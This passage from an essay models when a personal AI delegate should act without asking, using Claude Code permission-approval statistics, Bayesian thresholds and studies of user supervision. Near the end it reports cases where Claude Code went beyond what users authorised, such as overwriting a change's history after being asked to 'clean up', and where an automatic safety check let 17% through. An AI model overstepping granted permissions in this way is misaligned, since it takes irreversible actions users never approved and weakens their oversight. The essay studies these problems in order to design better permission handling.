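Real users seem to be closer to the bottom of this table. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. An earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave 93%. Anthropic published these figures while promoting a mode that replaces most of the prompts with an automatic check. A high approval rate doesn't prove inattention on its own, because most of the requests may have been harmless.

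To measure attention more directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

If the testers would have approved 99% of harmless commands, ten approvals early in a session would favour "wanted" by about 5.8 to 1, while ten late approvals would favour it by only 1.5 to 1. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than someone whose own files or money were at risk. But the decline during a session suggests that the users a delegate asks most often will give it the least reliable approvals.

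People do examine some requests. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, compared with 3% of its permission prompts. This may be partly because plans are more often wrong. Still, a delegate would probably learn more from showing the woman one itinerary with a total price than from asking her to approve a flight, a hotel and a taxi separately.

Even attentive approvals show only that the user wanted the actions, not that she wanted to stop seeing the requests. A user who insists on approving payments will approve nearly all of them, because most are for things she wants. Her record looks just like that of a user who would be glad never to see another payment request. Ten approvals may therefore be no evidence either way about whether a user wants to leave such decisions to the delegate. A remark such as "just book it" would distinguish the two users, and so would the answer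 to Friday's question about future decisions.

Even explicit permission can be misleading if the user gives it to stop the prompts. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code's users have either clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands or used a mode that skips permission checks. Someone who does this mid-task may be tired of questions and may not have thought carefully about what the agent should be allowed to do. Claude Code's auto mode sets aside any standing permission broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code.

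### Learning after the questions stop

Once the delegate has permission to make certain decisions without asking, it no longer receives approvals or refusals for them. Cursor, which makes a coding agent, reports that its agent interrupts the user in only about 7% of chats in automatic review mode. The delegate then has to learn from objections, reviews of what it did, and actions that the user reverses.

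Users seem to change how they supervise as they gain experience. In a February 2026 study of its own customers, Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. The share rose to over 40% with experience, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Interruptions also rose, from about 5% of turns to 9%. Many users therefore stopped approving each step but intervened more often when something looked wrong.

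Growing trust is only part of the explanation. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), The Greek Courier's reprint of the study, notes that Claude Code asks for approval by default, so some users may simply have been adjusting the settings to suit themselves. Programmers can also watch an agent work, but the woman doesn't watch her delegate book a restaurant, so the delegate can expect fewer interruptions.

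To see how much evidence a delegate loses by neither asking nor reporting, suppose it accepts client dinners under a permission its user never meant to give. If it asked her about a dinner, or she read about one in a report, she would object 70% of the time. Otherwise, she would notice the problem only 2% of the time.

| How the delegate gets evidence | Chance of an objection per dinner | Average number of dinners until she objects |
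|---|---|---|
| It asks before each one | 70% | 1.4 |
| It lists each one in a report, which she reads a quarter of the time | 17.5% | 5.7 |
| It asks before one in ten, chosen at random | 7% | 14 |
| It waits for her to notice | 2% | 50 |

With one client dinner a month, waiting for her to notice would take about four years. A report works much faster and hardly bothers her, but she reads it after the delegate has accepted. Occasional random questions prevent some mistakes but also interrupt a user who meant to give the permission. A delegate could use reports for restaurants and random questions for decisions that are harder to undo. The rows for the report and the random questions slightly overstate the delay because they leave out anything she notices herself.

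Reversals are harder to interpret. If a user cancels a dinner that the delegate accepted, she may be ill, dislike the client, or have wanted to decide for herself. Only the last reason concerns whether the delegate should make these decisions. The delegate could ask for her reason, and this question is worth more than most because the answer affects every later dinner.

Users may also work around a delegate without complaining. Some Electric Elves users began arriving a minute or two early for meetings, in case their agent decided they were late and postponed the meeting. An agent that learned only from complaints would have taken their early arrival as a sign that nothing was wrong.

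### Setting the thresholds

The delegate can make two errors about scope. It can ask when the user wanted the decision left to it, with a loss of *A*, or act when she wanted a say, with a loss of *B*. If *p* is the probability that she wants the decision left to the delegate, asking has an expected loss of *pA* and acting has an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*B*. The delegate should act without asking if

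*p* > *B*/(*A* + *B*)

The threshold depends on the ratio of the two losses. With a loss of 1 for each needless question, it might vary like this:

| Decision | Loss if she wanted a say | Probability needed to act alone |
|---|---|---|
| Restaurant with free cancellation | 4 | 80% |
| Refundable flight | 9 | 90% |
| Non-refundable flight | 99 | 99% |

These thresholds are for permission, while Maes and Kozierok's are for the agent's confidence in its prediction. Besides having permission, the delegate must be sure enough that it has picked the right restaurant.

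The delegate can sometimes lower a threshold by doing less. Horvitz (1999) recommends that an uncertain agent do a smaller part of the job correctly, so that the user has less to undo. If the delegate reserves a refundable fare instead of buying a non-refundable one, the threshold falls from 99% to 90%. It could also draft a message without sending it.

### When to widen the scope

A delegate could widen its scope only when the user explicitly tells it to, or it could do so after enough approvals. Waiting for explicit permission is safer, but a user who never thinks to give it will keep answering needless questions. Counting approvals spares her those questions, but it can give the delegate permissions she never intended.

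A delegate can treat repeated approvals as a reason to ask for a standing permission. Suppose it has asked its user about each of her 40 restaurant bookings in a year, and thinks there is a 60% chance that she would rather it didn't ask. At that rate, it can expect to ask 24 needless questions in the next year, and asking once whether it can book without checking could prevent them all. For web searches, where a mistake does almost no harm, the delegate could skip even that question.

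The form of a question affects how strong the answer is as evidence. Suppose the delegate thinks there is a 50% chance that the user wants it to book all work restaurants under $100 without checking, and it asks her at a quiet moment whether it may. If she would say yes 95% of the time when she wants this and 5% of the time when she doesn't, a yes raises the probability to 95%. That is enough for restaurants, and the same answer about refundable flights would be enough for those. Before booking non-refundable flights, the delegate should confirm exactly what the permission covers.

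A click on "don't ask again" in the middle of a task is weaker evidence. If half the users who want a say would click it just to get rid of the prompt, one click raises the probability that the user wants the decision left to the delegate from 50% to only 66%. The delegate could respond by asking fewer questions for the rest of the day and asking later whether to make the rule permanent.

### When to narrow it

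Objections deserve much more weight than approvals. Suppose the delegate is 95% sure that a user wants it to book restaurants without asking, and she then tells it that it should have asked. If she would object to 1% of bookings when she wants them left to the delegate, and to 30% when she wants a say, the probability that she wants them left to the delegate falls to 39%. The delegate should go back to asking, and it needs no special rule to reach that conclusion.

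If the delegate had been 99.9% sure that the user wanted it to book restaurants alone, it would need a second objection before it started asking again, because the same objection would lower the probability only to 97%, still above the threshold for restaurants. A fixed rule of asking again after one objection may still be better. If the delegate is wrong to start asking again, she can soon tell it to stop, because it now asks her at every booking. But if it is wrong to continue alone, it may not get another objection for a long time. It may also have become 99.9% sure from approvals that she gave without reading what she was approving.

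The rule works poorly for users who complain easily, because a delegate that narrows its scope after each objection and never widens it will eventually ask them about everything. The delegate can avoid this by checking what the objection was about. If a user objects to a restaurant booking only because she disliked the restaurant, the delegate should update its beliefs about her tastes and leave its scope unchanged. If she wanted a say in the choice, it can ask before the next few bookings and then offer to take them over again.

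### How far a permission extends

No user will give separate answers for every kind of decision, so the delegate has to apply what it knows about one kind to others. *Towards Informed Autonomy Design* proposes generalizing from the characteristics that decisions share. In the 2026 study, 126 people said how much autonomy they would want for 14 functions in a car and rated each function's characteristics. For a personal delegate, the relevant characteristics might be the price, whether the delegate can undo the action, and who else is affected.

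Suppose 80% of users who let a delegate book restaurants on its own would also let it buy concert tickets, compared with 30% of those who don't. If the delegate is 95% sure that a user lets it book restaurants, the probability that she would let it buy tickets is 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.3, or 77.5%. Certainty about restaurants would raise this only to 80%. If the delegate needs to be 90% sure before buying tickets, because she can't return them, evidence about restaurants will never be enough, and the delegate has to ask about tickets separately.

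A delegate can base its starting estimate on other people's decisions. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) describes a survey in which 205 people decided whether an agent could access or share data in imagined situations. Its model predicts a user's decisions from some of her own decisions and those of similar users. The classifier in the phone-permission studies also began with other people's answers. But the survey decisions had no consequences, and the conference reviewers called the model a preliminary design. A delegate could use such predictions to choose which permissions to ask for, but it would still need to ask, since similar users can't grant permission on her behalf.

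Current systems also have difficulty judging what a user's words authorise. Anthropic tested an early version of its automatic check on 52 real actions in which Claude Code had gone beyond what the user authorised, and the check let 17% of them through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as authorised. One user had asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, which didn't authorise it to overwrite the change's history. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action once before.

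These errors suggest that a delegate should generalize more cautiously from permission than from refusal. If the woman lets her delegate cancel a lunch with a colleague, it shouldn't infer that it may cancel a meeting with her director. If she objects when it cancels the lunch, it should ask before cancelling either.
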